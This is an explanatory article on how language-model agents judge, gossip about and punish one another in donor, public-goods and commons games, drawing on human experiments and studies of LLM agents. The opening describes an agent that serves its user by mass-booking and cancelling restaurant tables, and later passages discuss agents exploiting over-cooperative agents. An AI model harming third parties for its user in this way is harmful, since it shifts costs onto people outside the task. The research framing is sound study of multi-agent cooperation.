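# How language-model agents judge, gossip about and punish one another

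## The games, the cost of punishing and the human record

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, a system trained on text to produce text, to decide what to do next. Such agents write software, shop and make bookings for people, and they increasingly deal with agents that work for someone else. An agent can then serve its user in ways that harm others. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, give the example of an agent that reserves many restaurant tables for its user and cancels most of them at the last minute, which hurts the restaurants and other diners.

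Human groups limit this sort of conduct partly by informal means. People judge one another and pass the judgment on to others who did not see what happened (gossip), refuse to deal with offenders (ostracism), and sometimes give up something of their own to make an offender worse off (costly punishment). Researchers have now built the same means into groups of language-model agents, mostly in small economic games borrowed from experiments on people. These games are very different from tasks such as booking a restaurant, but they let researchers measure what an agent gains by cheating and what the others lose by responding.

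### How a model plays a game

An ordinary computer program runs the experiment. Each round, it sends every agent a prompt containing the rules, a record of the game so far and a request for a decision. The model responds with an action, such as contributing 15 points, often with a few lines of reasoning. The program then calculates the payoffs and includes the results in the next prompt. An agent therefore has no memory of the game beyond what is in the prompt, and the experimenter decides how much of the other agents' conduct each agent sees.

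Experiments differ in what they tell agents about the other players and about the goal. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed each agent its own last five rounds, along with everyone's contributions, sanctions and payoffs, but changed the players' labels every round. An agent could see that somebody had cheated but could not identify the cheat in the next round. In Vallinder and Hughes's game, the prompt names the partner and describes how that partner has treated others. It also says that the agent's goal is to finish with as many units as possible, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues stated no goal. An agent that keeps everything for itself is therefore better evidence about the model in their game than in Vallinder and Hughes's, where it is at least partly following instructions.

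### Three games

In the donor game, one agent can give up an amount c so that another receives a larger amount b. Partners change each round, so a donor cannot count on the agent it helped to return the favor. Vallinder and Hughes start each agent with 10 units and double whatever the donor gives up. An agent that gives 1 unit as donor and receives 2 as recipient gains 1 unit. It would gain 2 by giving nothing and still receiving 2, but if all agents reason that way, none of them gains anything.

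The public-goods game puts the whole group into one transaction. Each member starts with an endowment e and gives some amount g to a pool. The program multiplies the pool by a factor m and shares it equally among the N members, whatever each of them gave. With G for the sum of all contributions, a member's payoff is

e − g + mG/N

When the multiplier m is between 1 and the group size N, each point a player gives raises the group's total payoff but lowers the player's own. Each member gets back m/N from that point, and the lower this return, the stronger the temptation to keep the point. A multiplier of 1.6 gives a return of 0.4 in a group of four but only about 0.23 in a group of seven, so two experiments with the same multiplier can tempt players to quite different degrees.

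In the commons game, agents take from a shared stock instead of adding to a pool. An agent's payoff is its total harvest over the game. Whatever the agents leave regrows up to a limit, but an empty stock stays empty. Suppose that four agents share a stock of 80 and that whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to 80. They can each take 10 per round indefinitely. If one takes 20 while the others take 10, the remaining 30 regrows to only 60, and all four must take just 5 each in the next round to restore the stock to 80. Over the two rounds, the greedy agent gets 5 more than if everyone had taken 10 each time, and each of the others gets 5 less. If all four take 20 in the first round, they empty the stock and can harvest nothing more.

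In each game an agent that takes the benefit of others' cooperation without contributing is a free rider.

### What it costs to punish one free rider

The public-goods game shows the economics of punishment most clearly. In one version, four agents start with 20 points each, and every point given returns 0.4 points to each member, including the giver. If all four give everything, the pool holds 80 points and each agent ends with 32. If one agent keeps its 20 points while the others give theirs, each member receives 24 from the pool, so the free rider ends with 44. It gains 12 points by defecting, but the other three lose 8 each, so the group's total falls by 12.

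Suppose next that any agent, having seen the contributions, may spend 1 point to remove 3 from another. Spending 4 points cancels the free rider's gain exactly and leaves it with 32. Spending a fifth leaves it with 29, which makes defection a loss. But nobody receives the points spent or removed. The punisher loses 5 and the free rider loses 15, so the group destroys 20 points to punish an offence that reduced its total by 12.

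| What happens | The fourth agent | The other three | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give 20 | 32 | 32 each | 128 |
| Nobody gives | 20 | 20 each | 80 |
| The fourth agent keeps its 20 | 44 | 24 each | 116 |
| The same, and one contributor spends 5 on punishing | 29 | 24, 24 and 19 | 96 |

Making punishment free would not remove the difficulty, because the fine would still have to exceed 12 to make defection unprofitable, and the group lost only 12 from the offence. Group size matters more. With ten agents and the same return of 0.4, a single free rider still gains only 12 but the group loses 60, so five points of punishment start to look worthwhile.

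Punishment can therefore benefit the group of four only through its effect on later rounds. If the free rider contributes from then on, the group gains 12 points a round and is ahead after two rounds. If the threat of punishment is enough, nobody has to spend any points. If the free rider does not change its behaviour, or the game ends, the group does not recover the 20 points.

A contributor who spends all five points on punishing the free rider ends the round with 19, less than it would have had if nobody had contributed. The other two contributors keep their 24. If the free rider reforms, all three contributors are 8 points better off in the next round, which leaves the punisher with a net gain of 3 and each of the others with a gain of 8. Every contributor therefore does best when another contributor does the punishing. An agent that cooperates but leaves the cost of punishing to others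 is a second-order free rider, and if all the contributors behave that way, the first free rider goes unpunished. Agents could also punish those who fail to punish, under a rule called a metanorm, but they would have to spend points on that too.

Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment*, analysed a way to spread the burden of punishing. In their mathematical model, a random share of the cooperators has to punish each time and splits the cost. If anyone may meet anyone, and fines and punishers are frequent enough, there are two stable outcomes, in which either everybody cooperates or nobody does. The outcome depends on how many cooperate at the start, and in this model even half is too few. Sharing the duty makes it bearable for those who already cooperate, but it does not establish cooperation where few do.

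### Refusing to help

In the donor game, agents can sanction a free rider without losing anything in the short run. Under indirect reciprocity, agents help those who have a record of helping others, so a donor that meets a known free rider can decline to help. If helping takes 1 unit from the donor and gives the recipient 2, refusing saves the donor 1 unit and denies the free rider the 2 it would have gained. Costly punishment, by contrast, leaves the punisher poorer and takes away something the target already has.

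The method depends on donors knowing how recipients have behaved. Vallinder and Hughes cite a standard result for the simplest version, in which a donor's score rises when it gives and falls when it refuses, and donors help anyone whose score is high enough. This strategy resists free riders if qb > c, where q is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's score, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the donor. When the benefit is twice the cost, donors must know the score more than half the time. Gossip matters because donors in a large or thinly connected population may not know it that often.

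Its second weakness is that a justified refusal looks just like the offence. A donor that refuses to help a free rider may lose its own good standing, depending on the assessment rule, which observers use to turn an action into a reputation. There are second-order free riders here too, namely the agents that help everybody. While everyone cooperates, they do exactly as well as the agents that check records, so nothing stops them from becoming common. Once they are common, free riders can exploit them.

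Refusal also works only when it can be aimed at a particular agent. In a public-goods game, an agent can withhold only its contribution, which hurts everyone else in the group. If a contributor keeps its 20 points in protest, the free rider loses 8 points, but so does each of the two members who did nothing wrong. If costly punishment is ever worthwhile in such a game, it is because it can single out one agent.

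### What people do in these games

If all players were selfish and knew that the others were too, the option to punish would not change contributions. Nobody would pay to punish in the last round, so nobody would contribute in it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested this prediction on 112 students in Zurich, who played for money in groups of four with the endowment of 20 and the return of 0.4 used above. Each student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In groups that stayed together, average contributions were 7.5 tokens without punishment and 17.0 with it. By the final round, the averages were 3.2 without punishment and 18.2 with it, and 82.5 percent of players in the rounds with punishment were contributing everything they had. The effect was weaker when the groups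 were reshuffled every round, with average contributions of 3.7 tokens without punishment and 11.5 with it. Results were much the same in further sessions where no two people could meet twice, which is hard to explain if people punish only to raise their own future earnings.

In the fixed groups, players who were fined after giving less than their full endowment gave more in the next round in 89 percent of cases. Fixed groups still earned less with punishment than without it until the fourth round, and reshuffled groups until the last two of the ten. By the end, punishment had raised earnings by roughly 20 percent in the fixed groups and 10 percent in the others. This fits the worked example, in which punishment brings an early loss that a group recovers only if it stays together long enough. But instead of a 1-for-3 tariff, each point cut the target's earnings for the round by a tenth, and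 the price per point rose as one player assigned more of them. Three points were enough to make defection a loss for a lone free rider with 44 tokens. They cost 3 tokens in total if three players assigned one each, and 4 if a single player assigned them all. Because sharing the punishment was cheaper, these figures do not carry over directly to games with a flat tariff.

Fehr and Gächter's players could not choose whether punishment was allowed. Gürerk (2007), *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*, reports an experiment, first published in 2006 with Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, that gave 84 people this choice. Before each of 30 rounds, they chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group where they could do neither. In this experiment, each token spent on punishment did remove 3 from the person punished. Only 36.9 percent chose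 the sanctioning group at first, and its members earned less on average in the first round (38.1 against 44.4) because they were punishing heavily. By the last round, 92.9 percent had joined it. Over the whole experiment, its members contributed an average of 18.3 tokens out of 20, against 2.9 in the other group.

People seem to have migrated for money, since from the fifth round on a high contributor in the sanctioning group earned more than a free rider outside it. But money does not explain why 62.9 percent of those who moved took on the second-order cost of punishing as soon as they arrived. Nobody could single out a member for failing to punish, so the most profitable course was to contribute and let others do it. By the end, punishment had become so rare that the earnings of high contributors who punished were less than 2 percent below those of high contributors who did not. Rewards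 did much less to sustain cooperation. In a companion experiment in which the alternative group could reward but not punish, cooperation started fairly high and then decayed.

The encouraging results so far come from students in Switzerland and Germany. Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same experiment with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Players stayed in fixed groups of four, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target. In every city, some players punished people who had given at least as much as the punisher had. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment, though most later writers have in mind cases where the target gave more. Average contributions reached 18.0 tokens in Boston, where antisocial punishment was rare. In Athens, where it was common, they averaged 5.7, slightly below the 6.4 that players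 there gave when nobody could punish. Across the 16 cities, the rank correlation between antisocial punishment and average contributions was −0.90, and in five of them allowing punishment did not significantly change contributions.

Revenge is the most likely motive, though probably not the only one. Players who had just lost points to punishment spent more on antisocial punishment in the next round. The game did not tell them who had punished them, but they could reasonably guess that it was a high contributor. Antisocial punishment was also heavier in countries with a weaker rule of law and in those where more people thought tax evasion or fare dodging excusable, but this is little more than a correlation across 16 groups of students. The experimental result is firmer. Under the same rules and prices, contributions ranged from 29 to 90 percent of the endowment, depending on who was playing.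 Anyone who gives a group of agents the power to punish should expect the results to depend on the agents in a similar way, and should measure who gets punished as well as how much the group contributes.

All these players were anonymous and could not talk. In *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014) let people warn one another. The experiment involved 216 people, according to The Washington Post's *Go ahead and gossip. It's good for society*. Players readily passed on information about how others had behaved, and those who received it used it to seek out cooperative partners and exclude selfish ones, which made it safer to contribute. People who had been excluded later cooperated at about the same level as those who never had been.

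An earlier one-page article, *Gossip as an effective and low-cost form of punishment* (Feinberg, Cheng and Willer, 2012), argued that gossip achieves what punishment does with much smaller losses. The arithmetic of the four-agent game supports this for the sender. A warning avoids the 20-point loss that a deterrent fine causes, and it takes so little from the sender that a second-order free rider gains almost nothing by leaving it to others. But a warning has no effect until somebody acts on it. The listeners need a way to refuse the offender, such as choosing their partners or voting to exclude, and in a fixed public-goods group with neither option they still have to rely on fines.

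## Choosing what agents count as good and bad conduct

The assessment rule determines whether a donor can refuse to help a free rider and still keep its own good reputation. Anyone who builds a group of agents either chooses that rule or accepts the one the model already applies.

In the simplest version, every agent has a good or bad reputation, and the rule judges a donor by whether it helped and whether the recipient's reputation was good or bad at the time. The table gives the donor's new reputation in each of the four possible cases under four much-studied rules.

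| What the donor does | Image Scoring | Simple Standing | Stern Judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

The rules differ only when the recipient has a bad reputation. Image Scoring ignores the recipient's reputation. Under Simple Standing, a donor gets a bad reputation only by refusing to help a good recipient. Under Stern Judging, proposed by Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) in *Stern-Judging*, a donor also gets a bad reputation by helping a bad recipient. Under Shunning, a donor that meets a bad recipient gets a bad reputation whether or not it helps.

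An assessment rule covers only how agents judge others, so they also need a rule for how to act. Most theory assumes that agents are discriminators, which help good recipients and refuse to help bad ones.

### Refusing a known defector

Suppose agent A meets a known defector and refuses to help. Under Image Scoring, A now has a bad reputation. Agent B meets A next, refuses to help because of that reputation, and gets a bad reputation too. Both agents did what a discriminator should do, but others will now refuse to help them. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, call this the "Scoring dilemma". One accidental failure to help is enough to start the chain, even without a real defector.

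A short calculation shows how much damage this does. Suppose that everyone is a discriminator, that 1 percent of intended help fails, and that 1 percent of judgments come out wrong, with all agents sharing the same record. Let h be the share of agents in good standing. A donor that meets a good recipient comes out good about 98 percent of the time. Under Image Scoring, a donor that meets a bad recipient comes out good only by mistake, so in the long run

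h = 0.98h + 0.01(1 − h)

which gives h = 1/3. Two thirds of a group with no free riders in it end up with a bad name. Under Simple Standing or Stern Judging, the 0.01 becomes 0.99, because refusing a bad recipient is the right thing to do, and h rises to 0.98.

Image Scoring also gives self-interested donors a reason to help defectors. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) show in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* that under any rule that ignores the donor's own past standing, a good reputation among discriminators is worth exactly the benefit of being helped once. If helping takes 1 from the donor and gives the recipient 2, an agent that refuses a defector under Image Scoring saves 1 but can expect to lose 2. Under Simple Standing, the agent keeps its reputation either way, so it does better to refuse and save the 1.

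In 2004, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for better rules by checking 4,096 combinations of an acting rule and an assessment rule, including assessment rules that also consider the donor's own standing. Eight combinations, now known as the leading eight, kept cooperation close to complete, and agents that acted differently could not displace them. As Glynatsi and colleagues summarise them, good agents help each other and stay good, anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad, good agents may refuse bad ones without losing their standing, and bad agents can recover by helping good ones. Under Image Scoring and Shunning, by contrast, a good agent that refuses a bad one becomes bad. Simple Standing and Stern Judging, each paired with discriminators, are the only two of the eight that need no record of the donor's own standing.

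Agents could also decline to judge a donor that meets a bad recipient. Under this rule, which Sasaki and colleagues call Staying, the donor keeps the reputation it had. In their model, discriminators under the four rules in the table can displace free riders only if they start as at least c/b of the population, which is half when the benefit is twice the cost. Under Staying, a small minority is enough as long as errors of judgment are rare. An ordinary program can easily apply Staying by skipping the reputation update in these cases.

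Glynatsi and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed on whether people accept justified punishment as justified. Sasaki and colleagues cite experiments in which many participants seemed to judge by the action alone. A model that learned from human writing could plausibly have picked up either habit.

### The rules that models already apply

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, measured the habit in 21 models released between 2023 and February 2025. Each prompt described two people and the model's earlier opinion of one of them, good or bad. That person then needed help, and the other either gave it or did not. The model had to call the potential helper "good" or "bad". By combining five templates with 16 names from four world regions and a range of requests, the researchers produced 43,200 prompts, or 10,800 for each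 of the four cases. The share of "good" answers in each case is the model's assessment rule. Six of the models illustrate the range:

| Percentage of "good" verdicts | Helps good | Refuses good | Helps bad | Refuses bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | 100 | 0.4 | 95.6 | 13.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 100 | 14.5 | 99.6 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 100 | 19.7 | 99.7 | 68.5 |
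| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 100 | 2.5 | 83.8 | 68.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 100 | 2.2 | 26.5 | 82.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B (Google) | 96.1 | 0 | 46.1 | 0.7 |

When the recipient was good, every model followed the leading eight except Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023 that approved of almost everything. The other 20 differed in how they judged conduct toward bad recipients. Fourteen of them approved of helping in more than 95 percent of prompts, but their approval of refusing ranged from 3 to 73 percent. These models fell between Image Scoring and Simple Standing, and in most model families the newer and larger versions were closer to Simple Standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came near Stern Judging. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B fell between Image Scoring and Shunning.

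Pires and colleagues ran every model at the setting that makes it give its most likely answer, so an intermediate figure such as 62 percent mostly reflects differences between prompts, not how sure the model is. Approval of refusing a bad recipient was almost 40 percent lower when the request was concrete and its costs were explicit than when it was vague. Changing the names moved the average verdict by up to nearly 10 percent, and the models were more lenient towards a woman who refused a man than towards a man who refused a woman. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4, a Microsoft model, declined to answer many prompts, especially those that described a refusal or a vague request. Models tend to excuse refusal when the request is vague, so the percentages for these two may be too low.

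To predict the effect on cooperation, the researchers simulated populations of 100 people who always helped, never helped or helped only those with a good reputation, and who tended to copy whoever was earning more. Everyone adopted the model's verdicts. When recipients gained five times what helpers gave up and everyone shared one record of reputations, people helped in about 96 percent of encounters under Stern Judging, 75 percent under Simple Standing, 51 percent under Image Scoring and 24 percent under Shunning. Most of the models fell between 50 and 75 percent. The gap between Stern Judging and Simple Standing probably comes from second-order free riders, who help everybody. They lose their good reputation under Stern Judging as soon as they help a free rider, but keep it under Simple Standing.

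Small lapses in the easy cases can also lower predicted cooperation. GPT-4o looks close to Simple Standing in its judgments of how agents treat bad recipients, but its predicted level of cooperation is low because it excused about a fifth of refusals to help good recipients.

The ranking of models changes completely when agents hold their own opinions instead of consulting a shared record. Llama 3.3 70B, the best model under shared reputations, then produces almost no cooperation, while Claude 3.5 Haiku still produces a moderate amount. If A thinks D is bad and refuses to help, an onlooker who agrees about D approves of A, but one who thinks well of D considers the refusal unjustified and disapproves of A, so the onlookers now disagree about A as well as D. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* describes how populations under the leading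 eight can break up in this way into subgroups that hardly cooperate with one another. Image Scoring avoids the problem because it ignores the recipient's reputation.

These predictions are for simulated people who always accept a model's opinion, and no language-model agent played the game. The ranking of the rules and its reversal when opinions are private deserve more trust than the percentages.

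### Judging conduct in a group of three

Judging is harder in a public-goods game, because some of a player's partners may be good and others bad. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 262,144 combinations of acting and assessment rules for groups of three. The most robust 128 share a principle that the paper summarizes as "all good, help; one bad, halt". Players contribute when both partners are good, but if exactly one is bad, a player in good standing can withhold without losing that standing.

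How agents judge groups with one free rider affects the outcome far more than how they judge groups with two, because free riders start out rare in a cooperative population and two seldom land in the same group.

Good players give up some of their payoff by following the principle. With a contribution of 1 and a multiplier of 2, two good players who contribute alongside a free rider gain 0.33 each, while the free rider gains 1.33. If both good players withhold, all three gain nothing. As with a fine, the loss is worthwhile only if it keeps free riders from spreading later.

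Wei and colleagues put these cases to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro between September and December 2025. The player being judged could be good or bad, the partners could be both good, mixed or both bad, and the player could contribute or withhold. They asked about each of the 12 cases 50 times, under three types of prompt. In the basic prompt, they described the game and the reputations. In the second, they added the principles of the leading eight norms for two-player games as optional inspiration. In the third, they told the model to favour criteria that sustain cooperation and deter free riding, and explained that withholding can be an acceptable sanction.

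With the basic prompt, both models almost always approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding, much as under Image Scoring. Adding either kind of background made them less willing to approve of contributing alongside bad partners and more willing to accept withholding. The change was largest when both partners were bad. It was smallest when exactly one was bad, which is where the extra guidance matters most according to the theory, and the models still accepted withholding in only a minority of those runs.

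Wei and colleagues conclude that free riders could invade cooperation based on these verdicts. They base this on comparing the verdicts with the theory and did not watch agents play. The conclusion also depends on the game. At a multiplier of 1.1, only the 128 combinations that follow the principle are stable and cooperative. At a multiplier of 2, 656 combinations are, so a rule that breaks the principle may still be stable and cooperative.

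The wording may also have pushed the models towards Image Scoring. The researchers replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters, but still described contributing as voluntarily taking on a personal burden for a shared outcome, and asked whether the action was "acceptable". A model could easily rate such an act acceptable without rating it the best way to treat a free rider. The results also do not show that newer models have moved back from Simple Standing to Image Scoring, because Pires and colleagues asked a different question about a different situation.

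### Fitting the judging rule to the acting rule

An assessment rule can look sensible and still fail because it rewards something other than what the agents are supposed to do. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, tested this across all 1,048,576 combinations of 16 acting rules and 65,536 assessment rules, which could take account of both players' reputations and actions. A group of 1,024 combinations stood out as highly cooperative and highly stable. In each of them, agents with good reputations help others with good reputations and refuse to help those with bad ones. The assessment rule also matches the acting rule. As long as its partner behaves as prescribed, an agent gets a good reputation for following the acting rule and a bad one for breaking it.

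Reputations are useful if they let agents who follow the acting rule recognise one another. If agents who depart from the rule can earn equally good reputations, help goes to the wrong recipients.

Simple Standing is not consistent in this sense, because an agent that helps a bad recipient keeps its good name, even though discriminators refuse to help such recipients. Stern Judging is consistent with discriminators. In the donor game the difference is less serious than it sounds, because all of the leading eight are stable there. But Peña and colleagues assume an unlimited population, in which even a slight advantage over agents that help everybody is decisive. In the populations of 100 that Pires and colleagues simulated, luck can outweigh a slight advantage, which is probably why Simple Standing did worse than Stern Judging there.

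Inconsistency does more harm in other games. In a stag hunt, where each player does best by matching the other's action, agents that help everybody can displace discriminators under Simple Standing. Stern Judging works in the stag hunt but can fail in a snowdrift game, where the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. If errors are very rare, the only acting rule that survives in every game the paper considers is the "contrite discriminator", which acts like an ordinary discriminator while its standing is good and helps everyone while its standing is bad. The simplest assessment rule to match it is Consistent Standing, also one of the leading eight. Under this rule, a donor in bad standing regains good standing by helping a bad recipient, but a donor in good standing loses it by doing the same. A designer who wants one rule for several kinds of task therefore needs to record the donor's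 standing as well as the recipient's. These results assume that everyone shares one record of reputations.

With language models, the two rules can easily fail to match. *SODE* (2026) compared reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with ordinary instruction-tuned models. The reasoning models relied more on a partner's public score when deciding whether to cooperate. If selective agents like these work under a judge that applies Image Scoring, refusing to cooperate with free riders will damage their reputations. A test of judgment alone would not reveal this problem, so designers should also measure how the agents act.

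### Prescribing a rule or leaving it to the model

The surest way to prescribe a rule is to have an ordinary program judge conduct instead of the model. Given a record of actions and reputations, the program can apply the rule in any column of the first table. Names and phrasing then have no influence, and agents built on different models are treated the same way. The designer can also choose a rule that suits how agents get their information, using Stern Judging or Simple Standing when all agents see one record, and something closer to Image Scoring when each forms its own opinion.

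General instructions in a prompt are a much weaker tool. Pires and colleagues tried four of them on four models. When they told the models that the verdict could affect other people's choices and that the goal was to maximise cooperation, the models mostly moved towards Image Scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval of refusing a bad recipient fell from 69.9 to 44.3 percent, and its approval of helping one rose from 62.0 to 86.9 percent. That shift may be useful where opinions are private. With a shared record, though, Image Scoring leads to less cooperation than Simple Standing in the same simulations, so asking for cooperation could reduce it. When the researchers told the models to consider what would happen if everyone judged in the same way, Llama 3.1 8B's approval of helping a good recipient fell from 84.7 to 1.8 percent. Qwen 2.5 7B, from Alibaba, barely responded to any of the four instructions.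 None of them spelled out a rule, and a model might well follow an explicit four-line table more reliably.

A fixed rule that uses only the action and the recipient's reputation leaves out context, such as whether an agent refused out of greed or because it had nothing left to give. Some of the prompts in the study by Pires and colleagues involved a person who needed money to eat. Under Stern Judging, giving food money to someone with a bad reputation is an offence, and many people would reject that verdict. The models disapproved more of refusal when the need was concrete, which may be partly good sense. Agents can also convey more than a good or bad mark, as in the experiments on public gossip, where their messages vary in tone.

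Leaving the rule to the model keeps this flexibility, but the designer then has to find out what the rule is. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that the norms that arise among language-model agents depend on value-laden instructions and on training, and so cannot be worked out from the payoffs. The norms can also change with the model. Approval of refusing a bad recipient was 13.5 percent with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 62.1 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A group that switched from the first to the second would have changed its policy on justified refusal without anyone deciding to, so the four cases are worth retesting at every upgrade.

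## Public gossip in donor games

A donor can apply an assessment rule only if it knows something about the recipient. A central record can supply that knowledge, but agents that work for different people may not share one. They can still tell one another how other agents have treated them. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such messages can sustain cooperation among agents that care only about their own payoffs. In their system, ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network), all gossip is public.

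### How agents report on one another

Each encounter in ALIGN has an actor, a witness who sees what the actor does, and an audience of all the other agents, who learn about it only from the witness's message. In the donor game, the donor is the actor and the recipient is the witness, so the agent that reports a refusal is always the one that was refused, and nobody else can confirm the report.

Each agent uses its language model for an action module, which decides whether to help, and a gossip module, which writes the message about the donor. Both modules use the rules, the agent's own past encounters, the notes it wrote to itself after those encounters, and a permanent log of everyone's messages. The recipient picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes fewer than 150 words. Sending a message does not directly change anyone's payoff, including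 the sender's. After one donor repeatedly refused to help, DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode chose criticism and wrote that such behavior "must be harshly criticized to discourage future exploitation".

Zhu and colleagues told every agent that it was self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and that its only objective was to maximize its own total payoff. They did not tell agents to cooperate or keep track of reputations, but they did tell donors that the recipient would publish a permanent message about them that all future agents could read. In the main runs, they also explained how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium. An agent that cooperates under these instructions has worked out, with considerable help from the prompt, that a good reputation increases its own payoff.

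### When a good name is worth the cost

Before running any models, Zhu and colleagues worked out what perfectly self-interested agents would do. If everyone knows which round is the last, no donor should ever help, for the same reason that selfish players never contribute to a public-goods game of known length. Making every action public does not change the result.

If play continues indefinitely but only the donor and the recipient know what happened between them, the donor still gains nothing by helping, because the two will never meet again and nobody else can respond to something they have not heard about.

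Cooperation becomes possible when play is indefinite and reports are public. It then depends on the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit received in the next round. Agents alternate between donating and receiving. A donor that helps now, and that others will help in return, pays c in this round, receives b in the next, pays c in the one after, and so on. The stream is worth

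−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²)

A donor that refuses saves c, but the recipient reports it and nobody helps it again. It then has no reason to help anyone either, so the rest of the game is worth 0 to it. Helping is at least as good as refusing if γb ≥ c, or

γ ≥ c/b

In effect, the donor gives up c now to receive b one round later. The condition has the same form as qb > c, which applies when donors only sometimes know a recipient's score. In ALIGN's donor game, a donor who helps gives up 1 and the recipient gets 5, so the discount factor has to be at least 0.2.

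This makes cooperation an equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by departing from it alone. Universal defection is also an equilibrium. If no other agent ever helps, whatever the log contains, a donor that helps loses 1 and gets nothing back. The same happens if all the messages are false, since donors then have nothing useful to act on. Gossip can therefore support cooperation, but the mathematics doesn't determine which of the two outcomes a group of language models will reach.

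The proof also does not cover one case. In the gossip strategy that Zhu and colleagues analyse, recipients truthfully report whether the donor helped, and donors refuse anyone with a reported refusal. This amounts to Image Scoring, so a donor that refuses a reported free rider, as the strategy requires, loses all future help. If most other agents are still in good standing, the donor would do better to help the free rider. A natural fix would be for readers of the log to apply Simple Standing instead.

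### What the agents did

Zhu and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, classing four as chat models and four as reasoning models. They set the temperature to 0, so that each model gave its most likely answer, and ran every condition with five random seeds. Each of the 36 possible pairs in a group of nine agents met once, so each agent was the donor only four times in a game, and each figure below is based on 180 decisions. The last two columns come from games with no known end and a lower discount factor than the usual 0.99.

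| Percentage of encounters in which the donor helped | No gossip, no known end | Gossip, no known end | Gossip, known end | Gossip, γ = 0.5 | Gossip, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (chat) | 36 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 94 | 0 | 90 | 27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (chat) | 0 | 94 | 54 | 1 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (chat) | 8 | 60 | 0 | 62 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
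| o4-mini (reasoning) | 0 | 98 | 2 | 97 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct (classed as reasoning) | 0 | 73 | 0 | 65 | 52 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct (classed as reasoning) | 0 | 69 | 0 | 36 | 4 |

Gossip raised cooperation in all eight models, including six that did not cooperate at all without it. The size of the effect is less certain for the three lowest scorers, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen. Their standard errors are between 16 and 24 percentage points, so their order means very little.

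Six models stopped cooperating almost entirely when they knew when the game would end, as the theory predicts. GPT-4o mini and, to a lesser extent, Llama 4 Maverick kept helping. Zhu and colleagues call this over-cooperation, since a selfish agent should refuse. The operator of the whole group may well prefer it, because agents that help one another earn more, but any agent that works out that refusing is in its interest can exploit the ones that keep helping. A designer who relies on gossip among the six models that stopped cooperating should avoid announcing a final round.

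The discount-factor test is the closest check on the theory. At 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, o4-mini and Qwen almost never helped. At 0.5, above the threshold, DeepSeek and o4-mini helped most of the time. DeepSeek put the value of cooperating at about 2, which is what the formula gives for a discount factor of 0.5. GPT-4o mini always helped at both values, and Llama 4 Maverick helped less at 0.5 than at 0.1, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

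However, the discount factor was only a number in the prompt, and the game's length and payoffs stayed the same. Some models can evidently do this calculation when given the figures, but an agent in a real market would first have to estimate how likely it is to need its reputation again.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models follow incentives more closely and are not inherently less cooperative, whereas earlier work had linked reasoning to free riding. Their grouping of the models is a little doubtful, because "Instruct" in a model's name usually marks a version that answers without long reasoning. The cleanest comparison is between the chat and reasoning modes of DeepSeek-V3.1. Neither mode ever helped when there was no gossip or when the game had a known end, and both helped almost always when gossip could make helping worthwhile. They differed clearly only at a discount factor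 of 0.1, where the chat mode still helped in 27 percent of encounters.

The benefits of gossip varied more in other games. In one, five agents met in pairs, and both agents in a pair chose at the same time whether to help. When agents could gossip and the game had no known end, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner always cooperated, but Gemini cooperated only 23 percent of the time and Llama 17 percent. GPT-4o mini already cooperated 91 percent of the time without gossip, so its rise to 95 percent is weak evidence that gossip helped. In an investment game, one agent could entrust resources to another, and the amount tripled when transferred. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner invested nothing without gossip and 70 percent of its holdings with it. Kimi invested nothing in either case.

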